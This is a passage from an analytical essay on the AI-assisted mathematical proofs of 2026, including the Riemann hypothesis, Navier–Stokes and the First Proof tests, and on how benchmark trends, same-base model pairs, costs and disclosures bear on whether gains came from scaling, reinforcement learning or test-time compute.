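Whether a problem needed a new concept is harder to judge. In 2024, Maynard and Larry Guth improved a bound on how many exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis there could be. In *The Absurd Mathematician*, kwnorton quotes Maynard as saying that their techniques weren't the right ones for the hypothesis itself, which would need "some big idea from somewhere else". Stepanov's approach lacked a substitute for the derivative of a whole number, and Alpöge and Claude built one from theta lifts, which mathematicians had developed for other purposes.

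That looks more like the new connection Tao allowed for than a new type of mathematics. If closer study supports this reading, Tao was right about what the problem needed, and the surprise was that one mathematician and an AI system could find it within weeks. But connections and concepts are hard to separate, since a useful connection often gets a name and a theory of its own.

It may be years before anyone can judge this properly, because a good concept can look unimpressive until people have worked with it for a long time. Patel gives an example from astronomy in his interview *Terence Tao*. Copernicus was right to put the sun at the centre, but his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's because he used circular orbits.

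When nobody has tried the right approach to a problem, the obstacle is especially easy to mistake for a deep one. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years without success, following Erdős in treating it as a question about probability. A language model took a different approach and found a correct proof less than a page long. The proof reminded Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, of "The Book", in which Erdős imagined God writing down the most elegant proofs. Such a short proof suggests that the problem had stayed open because people kept starting from the same place, and so the time it had gone unsolved said little about how deep it was.

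Other arguments are too long for a person to handle. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages with extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on it but couldn't certify the whole proof. In a post cited by The Indian Express, Hales recalled that formalizing it took about 20 years of human work and produced around 500,000 lines of code.

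The Riemann proof also drew on unusually many areas of mathematics, and few people, Alpöge included, would know them all well. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already shown a promising approach to Navier–Stokes in 2023, so the amount of work 10,000 agents could do may have mattered more than a new approach.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture doesn't fit any of the four well, because the difficulty was finding it among infinitely many polynomial maps.

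### Hindsight and uncounted failures

Once a problem is solved, the path to the solution looks shorter than it did before. In August, after Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later, Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis by a different route. The article may well have been right about the August techniques, but nobody could see how close the other route was.

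The proof will probably look more natural as people work on it. Alpöge says he expects others to simplify it massively, in a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Simplification removes unnecessary machinery and shows how the remaining steps resemble known mathematics. A reader in 2030 may find it hard to see why experts expected to need a new theory. This makes what Maynard and Tao said before the proof useful, since they couldn't have adjusted it to fit the answer.

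The hypothesis has gone unproved for 167 years, but that doesn't mean mathematicians have worked on it constantly. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May that hardly anyone was working on it directly, though generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it and developed much of number theory along the way.

Judging a model only by its published successes causes a different error. In May, Marcus complained that "we have a numerator but not a denominator", because OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried. Suppose a company gives a model 4,000 open problems. The model solves 80% of the 400 that need only an untried direction and 1% of the 3,600 that need a new concept. If the company publishes all the solutions, there will be 320 of the first kind and 36 of the second. Problems that need a new concept would then make up about 10% of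 the published results, despite being 90% of the problems tried.

The published results mainly show what the model is good at, so someone who reads only those results could conclude that most open problems just needed enough patience to solve. Knowing how many problems the model failed to solve would help, but an observer would also need to know why those problems were hard.

Some test results do include failures. In June, the best model solved six of ten previously unseen research-level problems in the First Proof test (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). OpenAI's October release also came with a count of the problems given to the model, about 4,000. Both give a better idea of how often models succeed than a list of successes does, though ten problems is a small sample.

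The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because people chose it in advance, rather than picking it afterwards because an AI system happened to solve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, pointed out that they had named it as a warning sign. But a single problem, even one chosen in advance, can't show how many others of similar depth a model could solve.

### Who steered, and which version fell

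Strogatz's comparison matters most for the claim that AI supplied a missing concept. Alpöge deserves much of the credit if the decisive idea was to look for Stepanov's multiplicity in the setting Alpöge chose, but Claude deserves more if it was the length of the chain of theta lifts, which Claude proposed. Mathematicians can agree on who contributed each idea and still disagree about whether an AI system overcame the obstacle.

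The quasi-Riemann proof may be better evidence of what a model can do with little help, even though it is a weaker theorem. It came from a run on thousands of problems, so close human guidance on each one is unlikely. But OpenAI hasn't shown in detail how people chose or worded the problems, and they may have guided the model that way.

Mathematicians' judgements also depend on which version of a problem was solved. OpenAI solved what Alberto, in *Millennium Pastimes*, calls the "forced version" of Navier–Stokes. The official prize statement allows an outside force, but OpenAI's proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down on its own. Someone who cares most about that question could accept the proof and still think the main obstacle remains. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November result is stronger than OpenAI's, so anyone judging the problem has to specify which result they mean.

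By contrast, the Lean theorem for the Riemann hypothesis matches the statement mathematicians had been trying to prove. Keating considers the generalised version "vastly more important", and the proof covers that too, for Dirichlet L-functions.

For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI released both a paper and a Lean proof. The Indian Express mentions a preprint arguing that the two give different proofs. If so, the theorem could still be true, but readers of the paper would be studying a different proof from the one Lean checked.

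### Is a proof that nobody understands progress?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the proofs mathematicians value have to be intelligible and shareable. A reader of a traditional proof can, in principle, follow the steps and see why the theorem holds without taking anybody's word for it. Mathematicians do trust one another about areas they don't know, but someone in each area has understood the argument. If no person can follow a proof, everyone has to rely on the software and the people who ran it.

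Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objects on similar grounds. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all".

Tao uses a different standard. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao's lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer. Tao accepts that AI can generate proofs, but wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on that and more on "proof digestion", which includes refereeing and explaining proofs. He thinks the most valuable part comes when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He had already proposed a practical test in the spring. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that he cared whether someone could give a talk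 on a proof and take questions.

The main reply is that knowing a statement is true is useful even before anyone understands why. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of existing results assume the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof turns these into unconditional theorems. Calling the proof an "empty triumph" is therefore too strong, even if it never explains anything.

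Understanding can also follow quickly. People had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called the implications "staggering". A week after OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, human researchers adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reports. The Riemann proof is taking longer to understand. McBurnett describes a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University prepared with Claude. The account lists the steps readers still have to take on trust.

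A readable argument can also be wrong. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, told reporters in November that Masullo's draft was credible and had no major gaps. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the draft in Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians make mistakes and rely on one another to catch them, but catching these mistakes so quickly took a proof checker and a lot of computer help.

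Poor writing makes AI-assisted mathematics needlessly hard to understand. In August, Alpöge released a nearly 100-page paper, written using Claude, on whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (roughly, a consistent way to do calculus on it with complex numbers). Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine the paper was "so poorly written" that readers would struggle with it. Tao says AI has a "decidedly mixed" record of explaining mathematics because it dwells on trivial points and rushes past interesting ones.

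Conrad also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. This complaint is about conduct and has no bearing on whether the proof overcame a fundamental obstacle, although press reports often group it with judgements about the mathematics.

Explaining a proof later can't replace everything people learn by working towards it themselves. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* summarises Tao's argument that people who work slowly on a problem also gain expertise, record instructive dead ends and find new questions. In a lecture at Caltech in October, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the landscape around them. An expert who reads a finished proof gets the result and perhaps the idea, but misses much of that exploration. Gowers fears there may also be fewer experts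 to read it if solving problems no longer gives people a reason to spend years learning the subject.

### What novelty reveals about training

These judgements are not a sound basis for inferring how the models were trained. Familiar ideas do not show that the gains came from scaling, with a large model recalling and combining what it read in pretraining. Nor does a surprising idea show that they came from reinforcement learning, which lets a model discover things that no person wrote down.

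Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, new or old. A model trained on thousands of solvable problems will mostly learn to choose known tools, put them in a good order and notice when they fail. The familiar ideas that Keating found in the quasi-Riemann proof are therefore what a model trained this way might produce. Bloom's explanation doesn't favour scaling either. The technical knowledge he describes probably comes mostly from pretraining, but R1-Zero acquired patience through reinforcement learning, and developers also get it by using more compute at answer time.

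Surprising steps can come from searching through known material. If a model produces a strange but useful step once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of producing that step at least once in 50,000 attempts. If a checker can recognise the step, readers see it in the finished proof but don't see the tens of thousands of failed attempts. The step looks like insight, although the model found it through repeated attempts, without further training.

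How surprising a step seems also depends on the reader. An expert in one branch of number theory may be surprised by a tool that is routine in another. A model that learned from papers in both branches could combine methods from the two without having invented either method.

Yates compares the Riemann proof to "Move 37", which astonished Go experts when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo had learned from human games and then from games against itself, and it searched ahead during play. The experts couldn't tell from the move alone how much each of these had contributed. DeepMind could investigate by running versions of the program with some parts removed. A comparable experiment for the proofs of 2026 would give the same problem, human guidance and budget to two versions of one base model, with and without reinforcement learning.

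## What can an outsider infer from scores, prices and trends?

Only the developers could run that experiment on the models behind the 2026 proofs. Everyone else has to infer the source of the gains from benchmark scores, release dates, prices and a few independent tests. Larger pretraining, reinforcement learning and more test-time compute should each affect this evidence somewhat differently.

### The speed-up of 2024

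If a new training method caused the gains, progress should have sped up when developers adopted it. Epoch AI tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from nearly 40 benchmarks. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, five months after the change.

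That date is uncertain. The analysis uses 17 record-setting models, and its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Taken literally, the date counts against reinforcement learning and favours an earlier cause, such as better pretraining. But when Epoch AI applied the same method to data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, the speed-up came in October 2024, a month after o1-preview.

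Epoch AI's method dates the change in trend by fitting two straight lines that have to meet. If scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, it would place the change too early, because connected lines can't show a jump. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and let them start at different heights. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year and reasoning models 14. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, the two cross in early February 2024, so a jump in September can make connected lines bend months before it happens.

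A problem with dates may have had the same effect. The earlier dataset lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points, with a date of May 2024. The later one lists a May version at 127.2 points and a September version at 132.7.

Long reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration, though, because the scores of non-reasoning models also began rising faster. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, ending with GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so the slow first year may be partly noise. Some of the later models may also have learned from outputs of reasoning models.

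Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to older scores and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, though several other accelerating curves also did well. Developers had started using more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and long written reasoning within the same few months, so an outsider can't tell from the timing which mattered most.

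The size of the speed-up also depends on how Epoch AI defines a point. In its mathematics index, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and another to 88%. The formula makes those two steps equal, but nothing guarantees that they represent equal amounts of mathematical skill. *General capability* adds that people choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, which makes a change in the trend harder to interpret.

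### One base, two models

Two models built on the same base have the same pretraining, so a large difference between them must come from something after pretraining. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. The Qwen and Kimi models below also appear to share a base within each pair, judging by their names and sizes. All scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Pair | Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Difference |
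|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) and R1 (May 2025) | 137.1 | 142.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking (both July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) and K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |

The differences are close to the 4.7-point jump between the two trend lines. Non-reasoning models, at the rate they were improving, would have taken about nine to twelve months to make each gain. But Epoch AI estimates that R1 used only about 18% more training compute than V3.

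This is the best public evidence that training after pretraining made a large difference at close to commercial scale, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the longer answers reasoning models write. Switching reasoning off in a single model helps a little to separate them, since the parameters stay fixed. If the gains came only from longer answers, the model with reasoning off should score no better than its predecessor. But even with reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote longer answers than its presumed base, so this test doesn't fully remove the effect of length.

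The gains within the pairs are also only part of the progress since 2024. The best score rose by about 34 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and switching from an ordinary model to a reasoning model accounts for five to seven of those points. Most of the rest came from later reasoning models, which may have had larger base models, more reinforcement learning, better data or all three.

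Even the five to seven points may understate the effect of reinforcement learning. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4 points higher than the December version, and Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both. If DeepSeek trained the March version on R1's solutions, reinforcement learning raised both scores in the second pair, so the difference between them leaves out part of its effect.

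GPT-4.5 is a rough comparison for pretraining. It scored 8.3 points more than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a bigger gain than in any of the four pairs. But less than seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model with almost the same score, so a very large pretraining run wasn't the only way to make a gain of about that size.

The nearest equivalent for test-time compute is OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points more than GPT-5. The gap was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5, and even the largest of these is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. But the index averages over many questions, including ones the ordinary version already gets right, so extra compute could matter much more on a hard proof.

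### Tokens and dollars

GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with far fewer tokens, so newer models' gains can't all come from running for longer. Something in the model must have improved, and that improvement could have come from larger pretraining, more reinforcement learning, or distillation from a stronger model.

Cost per token might indicate whether a gain came from a larger model or a new way of training, since larger models usually cost more to run per token. If a model improved through pretraining at a larger size, its score would rise more per token than per dollar. But customers see only prices, which also depend on chips, competition and the company's target profit. If a company halves its price, its model's score per dollar doubles without any new training.

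### Problems with no published solution

High scores on old problems may partly reflect remembered answers. To rule this out, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released *First Proof* (February 2026), which poses ten questions from their own research. They had proved each result in about five pages or less but had never posted the proofs online or presented them in public. A model that depends on finding or remembering a solution should fail on these questions.

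According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AI systems solved more than half of the ten First Proof problems, with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI tried all ten with an unreleased model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company says at least five of its proofs are probably correct and withdraws its earlier claim about a sixth.

According to OpenAI, researcher James Lee tried the model on the problems while it was still being trained to reason rigorously for many hours at a time. It solved two at first and, by OpenAI's assessment, at least three more later. Since this happened within about a week, the improvement probably didn't come from a larger pretraining run.

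Lee's team also retried problems over several days, sometimes suggesting strategies that had looked promising earlier. For some problems, people picked the best of several attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so repeated attempts over a few days can be mistaken for learning.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, avoided most of these difficulties. They ran every system themselves on ten new problems, gave the systems no human help, and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the anonymous solutions. They tested GPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and combine the results. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that was correct or easily repaired.

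Two of the harnesses, ProofCouncil and one from UCLA, relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Comparing them with GPT-5.5 Pro alone shows what extra test-time compute adds when the underlying model stays almost the same. These are the results for the first four problems:

| | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, computability | Passed, $13 | Passed, $49 | Passed, $189 |
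| Problem 2, discrete geometry | Passed, $12 | Passed, $86 | Passed, $562 |
| Problem 3, probability | Failed, $16 | Passed, $712 | Failed, $637 |
| Problem 4, metric geometry | Failed, $10 | Failed, $951 | Failed, $208 |
| Total for all problems | $117 | $3,186 | $4,799 |

The extra spending changed the outcome on only one of these four problems, and only for one harness. Referees did find that harnesses could improve on the underlying model's mathematics, but the two here cost 27 and 41 times as much. (ProofCouncil's total leaves out one problem, which it missed because of a technical fault.)

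A test the organisers ran in April makes extra compute look more useful. Ordinary GPT-5.5, at high settings with a 30-minute limit, solved none of the ten problems. GPT-5.5 Pro solved several a month later, presumably with the same underlying model. The comparison is skewed, though, because the organisers were looking for problems that ordinary models couldn't solve by a standard approach.

Even an unpublished problem may closely resemble a published one. For Problem 2, Richard Schwartz of Brown University adapted his published theorem about paper Möbius bands so that nobody could apply the original directly. He expected a good student who knew the earlier proof to solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof to the new setting. Two of them reproduced his labels without citing him.

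The systems seem to have drawn on broad knowledge here, but the result doesn't show where that knowledge came from. They had limited internet access, so they may have downloaded Schwartz's paper rather than learned it in pretraining. On Problem 3, by contrast, both harnesses missed the link to a known conjecture that the human solution depended on. ProofCouncil still proved part of the result with an argument that the referees considered new.

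Ten problems is also a very small sample. If a system solves five of them, its true success rate on similar problems could be from about 19% to 81%. First Proof is good evidence that models can solve research problems that have no published answer, but it is too small to compare training methods.

### Older models on newly solved problems

Another test is to give a newly solved problem to an older model. If the older model succeeds on the same budget, the breakthrough depended more on choosing a good question than on new training. Repeated failures by the older model would suggest that the newer one is better, though they wouldn't show why.

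GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable reportedly reproduced one of Astra's ten results from August, a proof that non-sofic groups exist. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes, and nobody had known whether every group was sofic. Mowshowitz takes these later proofs as a sign that existing models could already have proved more theorems than anyone had asked them to.

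But the later attempts had an advantage. Before August, a mathematician could have spent a long time asking models to prove that every group is sofic. After August, mathematicians knew which statement to ask them to prove, and a model with internet access might have found part of the proof online.

People are also much more likely to publicize successes than failures. If the older model solves the problem in one attempt out of 200, and people make 1,000 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. A post about that success would look the same if the model succeeded every time. Tao described AI mathematics to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

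A rerun is much more useful when someone fixes the budget and publishes every attempt. Epoch AI did this with the two Erdős problems that Astra always solved and four other models never solved.

### Which fields have improved

If RLVR caused the gains, they should be largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Larger pretraining should produce more even gains across subjects because the training text covers many of them. More test-time compute could produce much the same pattern as RLVR, since a longer search helps most when a model can test its attempts.

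Andrej Karpathy, who used to work at OpenAI and Tesla, argues that whether a task can be verified largely determines how fast AI improves at it. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, he writes that progress on other tasks has to come from generalization or weaker methods such as imitation. The Decoder describes progress in creative work and strategy as stalled, but gives no measurements.

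Epoch AI's April report partly supports him. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their efforts. The fourth, WeirdML, improved at a steady rate. It also tests programming, but models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, a task has to resemble the training, as well as be checkable, for progress on it to speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

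Gains can also spread from one field to another. The *Absolute Zero* models practised only on code but got better at mathematics, whereas the *DAPO* model's training in mathematics didn't help it on a test with many physics problems. In *On the Interplay*, practice carried over to another setting only if pretraining had included enough material from that setting.

These experiments suggest that gains from reinforcement learning spread furthest into areas that pretraining has already covered. Broad gains would therefore be hard to interpret, and less informative than narrow ones, because they could come from better pretraining, transfer, or both. But none of the experiments tested whether practice in mathematics improves work such as legal advice or historical writing, where even experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

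First Proof offers a small comparison within mathematics. Its referees judged whether each proof was correct, which training can reward, and commented on its references and exposition, which are harder to check automatically. They found missing or incorrect references in 23 of the 39 solutions, including eight of ten from GPT-5.5 Pro alone and five of ten from the UCLA harness.

The solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some called a crucial claim standard without proving it, or cited a paper that didn't contain it. A system might well write like this because it was trained mainly to reach correct results, or because it imitates human papers, which also call difficult steps standard. However, referees thought GPT-5.5 Pro's exposition of Problem 1 was perhaps slightly better than typical human writing.

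We would need similar reviews of older models to know whether correctness has improved faster than exposition. Other skills have no test at all. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Mathematics and programming are the easiest fields both to test and to train on, so gains may seem more concentrated there than they are, because progress in other fields is harder to measure.

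### How far one observation should move an opinion

Suppose someone thinks RLVR and larger pretraining are equally likely to be the main cause of recent gains. They then learn that the gains are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Let the probability of this pattern be 0.6 if RLVR is the main cause and 0.2 if pretraining is. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that RLVR is the main cause becomes

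(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Undisclosed data weakens this conclusion. A developer could have added huge amounts of mathematics and code to pretraining, which might make the same pattern as likely as RLVR does. If there is an even chance that this happened, the probability of the pattern under pretraining is 0.4, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6. The answer then falls from 75% to 60%.

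Distillation weakens the inference further, because it can make a model good at mathematics without any reinforcement learning of its own. If this raises the probability of seeing the pattern without RLVR to 0.5, the answer falls to 55%, only slightly above the initial 50%. Distillation also makes the question less clear, because the teacher model may have acquired its skill through RLVR.

Combining several tests helps only if they provide separate evidence. If one observation raises the probability from 50% to 75%, a second, independent observation of equal strength raises it to 90%. But the speed-up in the trend and the concentration in mathematics come largely from the same models and benchmarks. If the second of these follows from the first, the probability stays at 75%.

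### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers can also estimate how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch AI's index, which puts models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. The paper uses this method to estimate how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient. Its estimate is higher than those from earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

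Such an estimate counts any improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. By Epoch AI's figures, R1 scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3 with only 18% more training compute, so nearly all of that gain would count. Some of it came from reinforcement learning and some from longer answers, which add nothing to training compute but take a good deal more compute when the model is used.

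Gundlach and colleagues, also writing in late 2025, come closer to identifying causes because they changed specific parts of pretraining and measured the effect. But their experiments stop before reinforcement learning, so they leave out the new training methods. The other study includes those methods but doesn't isolate their effect.

Estimates from benchmark scores also need compute figures, which Epoch AI has for far fewer closed models than open ones. It fills some gaps by assuming how much compute reinforcement learning used relative to pretraining. For Grok 4, it assumed a range of 10% to 100% and took a value in between. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it assumed a range of 1% to 100%. Any estimate of how much reinforcement learning mattered that relies on the resulting compute totals would partly reflect these assumptions.

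### What developers say

Developers know how they trained their models, so their statements can settle questions that scores can't. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it had optimised its 2025 olympiad model "very little" for the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI has since said the company's training methods aren't specific to mathematics, so other sciences should see similar progress.

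Bubeck's claim about methods may well be true, but OpenAI sells general-purpose models and has an interest in making it. His prediction about other sciences is more useful, because outsiders can check it later. One of his posts also shows how easily people can misread a brief announcement. He wrote that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten open Erdős problems, and many readers thought the models had produced new proofs. The models had mostly found existing solutions in the literature. Bubeck says OpenAI's models have since produced more than ten new solutions.

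Admissions of failure deserve more weight because a company has little reason to invent them. For example, OpenAI withdrew a First Proof solution, and Noam Brown acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems. Outsiders can't learn from either admission how the models were trained.

Independent assessors with inside access could supply some of the information outsiders lack. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the website Globaia, METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Globaia also reports that a check was planned of how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, and that Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached conclusions.

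### The tests ranked, and what would beat them

This ranking goes from the most to the least useful for explaining where the gains came from.

| Test | Strength | What it can show | What confuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that share a base | Strong | How much training after pretraining adds | Longer answers, and distillation into the weaker model |
| One model at several budgets | Strong | What extra test-time compute adds | Different prompts and tools |
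| Older models rerun, with every attempt published | Fairly strong | Whether the newer model is better | Pretraining and reinforcement learning can both produce the difference |
| Newly written problems | Moderate | Whether success depends on published answers | Few problems, and similar published work |
| Score per token | Moderate | Whether longer answers explain a gain | Distillation |
| Profile across fields | Moderate if gains are narrow, weak if broad | Whether gains follow automatic checking | Specialised data, transfer and uneven testing |
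| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Weak | How fast overall efficiency improves | Guessed compute, and many causes counted together |
| Break in a trend | Weak | That something changed in 2024 | Several changes within a few months |
| Score per dollar | Weak | What customers can afford | Prices, chips and profit margins |
| A single success by an older model | Very weak | That the model can sometimes solve the problem | Unreported failures, and knowing the answer exists |

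The most useful disclosure would be scores for one large model at each stage of training. A developer could test the model after pretraining, after mid-training and at several points during reinforcement learning, with the same token limits each time. Testing two sizes of base model this way would supply real scores for the four-score table needed to divide a gain between scale and RLVR. The developer would also need to report the compute used at each stage and whether the training data included solutions written by other models.

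To interpret a famous AI proof, an outsider needs to know how many problems were tried, how many attempts were made at each, how much they cost and how much humans helped. Tao makes a similar point in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) with a deliberately vague conjecture that "some" AI tools will succeed in mathematics at "some" expense, with "some" human supervision and success rate. The First Proof organisers supplied most of these details for their second round by publishing the prompts, costs, logs and failed solutions.

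A company could disclose all this without releasing its model, or let an outside group run the tests and publish the numbers. Anyone with enough computing power can already run most of these comparisons on Olmo 3, though its largest version is small by commercial standards.

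## What does the answer change in a forecast?

Both explanations fit the same past scores but lead to different forecasts. Forecasters who attribute the gains to scaling should watch budgets and chip supplies, while those who attribute them to new methods have to allow for discoveries whose timing can't be predicted.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a score rises by 25 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and developers use four times as much compute each year. (These numbers are invented.) The score then rises by 25 × log₁₀ 4, or about 15 points a year. If scaling is the main cause of progress, a forecaster can extend that trend until developers run short of chips, electricity, data or money. If a shortage limits them to doubling their compute each year, the score rises by only 7.5 points a year. Forecasters would get some warning of the slowdown from plans for new data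 centres.

If new methods are the main cause, progress comes in steps. Scores might rise slowly for three years and then jump within months of a discovery. A forecaster can estimate how often such discoveries happen, but can't use budgets and construction plans to predict the date of the next one.

Researchers may also find a method that developers then spend years scaling up. In this invented example, each method adds 2 points in its first year, 6 in each of the next two and 2 in its fourth and last, and researchers find a new one every two years.

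| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | – | – | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Method C | – | – | – | – | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total if nobody finds C | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

From year 3 on, the score rises by 8 points a year, although no single method lasts more than four years. If nobody finds method C, the gain drops only from 8 points to 6 in year 5, which a forecaster could mistake for noise, and then collapses in year 6. This pattern seems closest to what happened after 2024, when developers adopted RLVR and then kept scaling it, and it means that a smooth trend is weak evidence that the trend will last.

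### Putting a number on unpredictable methods

Suppose methods as important as the one behind o1 arrive at random, at an average rate of 0.3 a year. The probability that none arrives in t years is e^(−0.3t), so the chance of at least one is about 45% over two years and 78% over five.

To see what this does to a trend forecast, suppose a score has risen by 10 points a year over a long period, and each new method added 8 points. At 0.3 methods a year, they contributed 2.4 points a year on average and everything else contributed 7.6. For the next two years, a straight line predicts a gain of 20 points. Treating the methods separately gives this instead:

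| New methods in two years | Probability | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 15.2 |
| One | 33% | 23.2 |
| Two | 10% | 31.2 |
| Three or more | 2% | 39.2 or more |

The average gain is still 20 points, but the most likely gain is about 15, and there is roughly a one in eight chance of a gain above 30. If other influences add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the straight-line forecast has a 90% range of about 13 to 27 points. Allowing for new methods widens the range to about 10 to 34, with most of the increase at the top.

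The rate of 0.3 is also a guess. A forecaster might get it by counting three comparable methods in ten years, but such a small count is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.88 a year. The chance of at least one new method in two years could then be anywhere from 12% to 83%. People also disagree about what counts as a new method, since RLVR built on older reinforcement learning.

### Fields without a cheap verifier

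The choice of explanation changes the forecast most for work such as legal advice or historical writing, where no program can check the result. If larger pretraining drives progress, these fields should improve steadily with the others. If RLVR drives it, they should lag behind mathematics until someone finds a suitable reward, and then they could improve quickly. The small experiments on transfer suggest an outcome between these two.

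If developers find methods and then scale them, each field may have its own period of rapid improvement, and progress in one won't predict when another's will begin. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an older example. In 2013, a forecaster could have extended the trend in speech recognition to estimate its scores for 2015, but that trend would not have shown that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

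A field that lacks a verifier can also gain one. In early 2025, it seemed that only experts could grade olympiad proofs written in ordinary language, but by November DeepSeek had trained a model to grade them. A proof is either valid or not, though, and a competent reader can usually find out in hours. In his interview with Terence Tao, Patel points out that confirming a correct scientific idea can take decades or longer. A model that produces ideas faster does not shorten that wait. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

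### How earlier forecasts turned out

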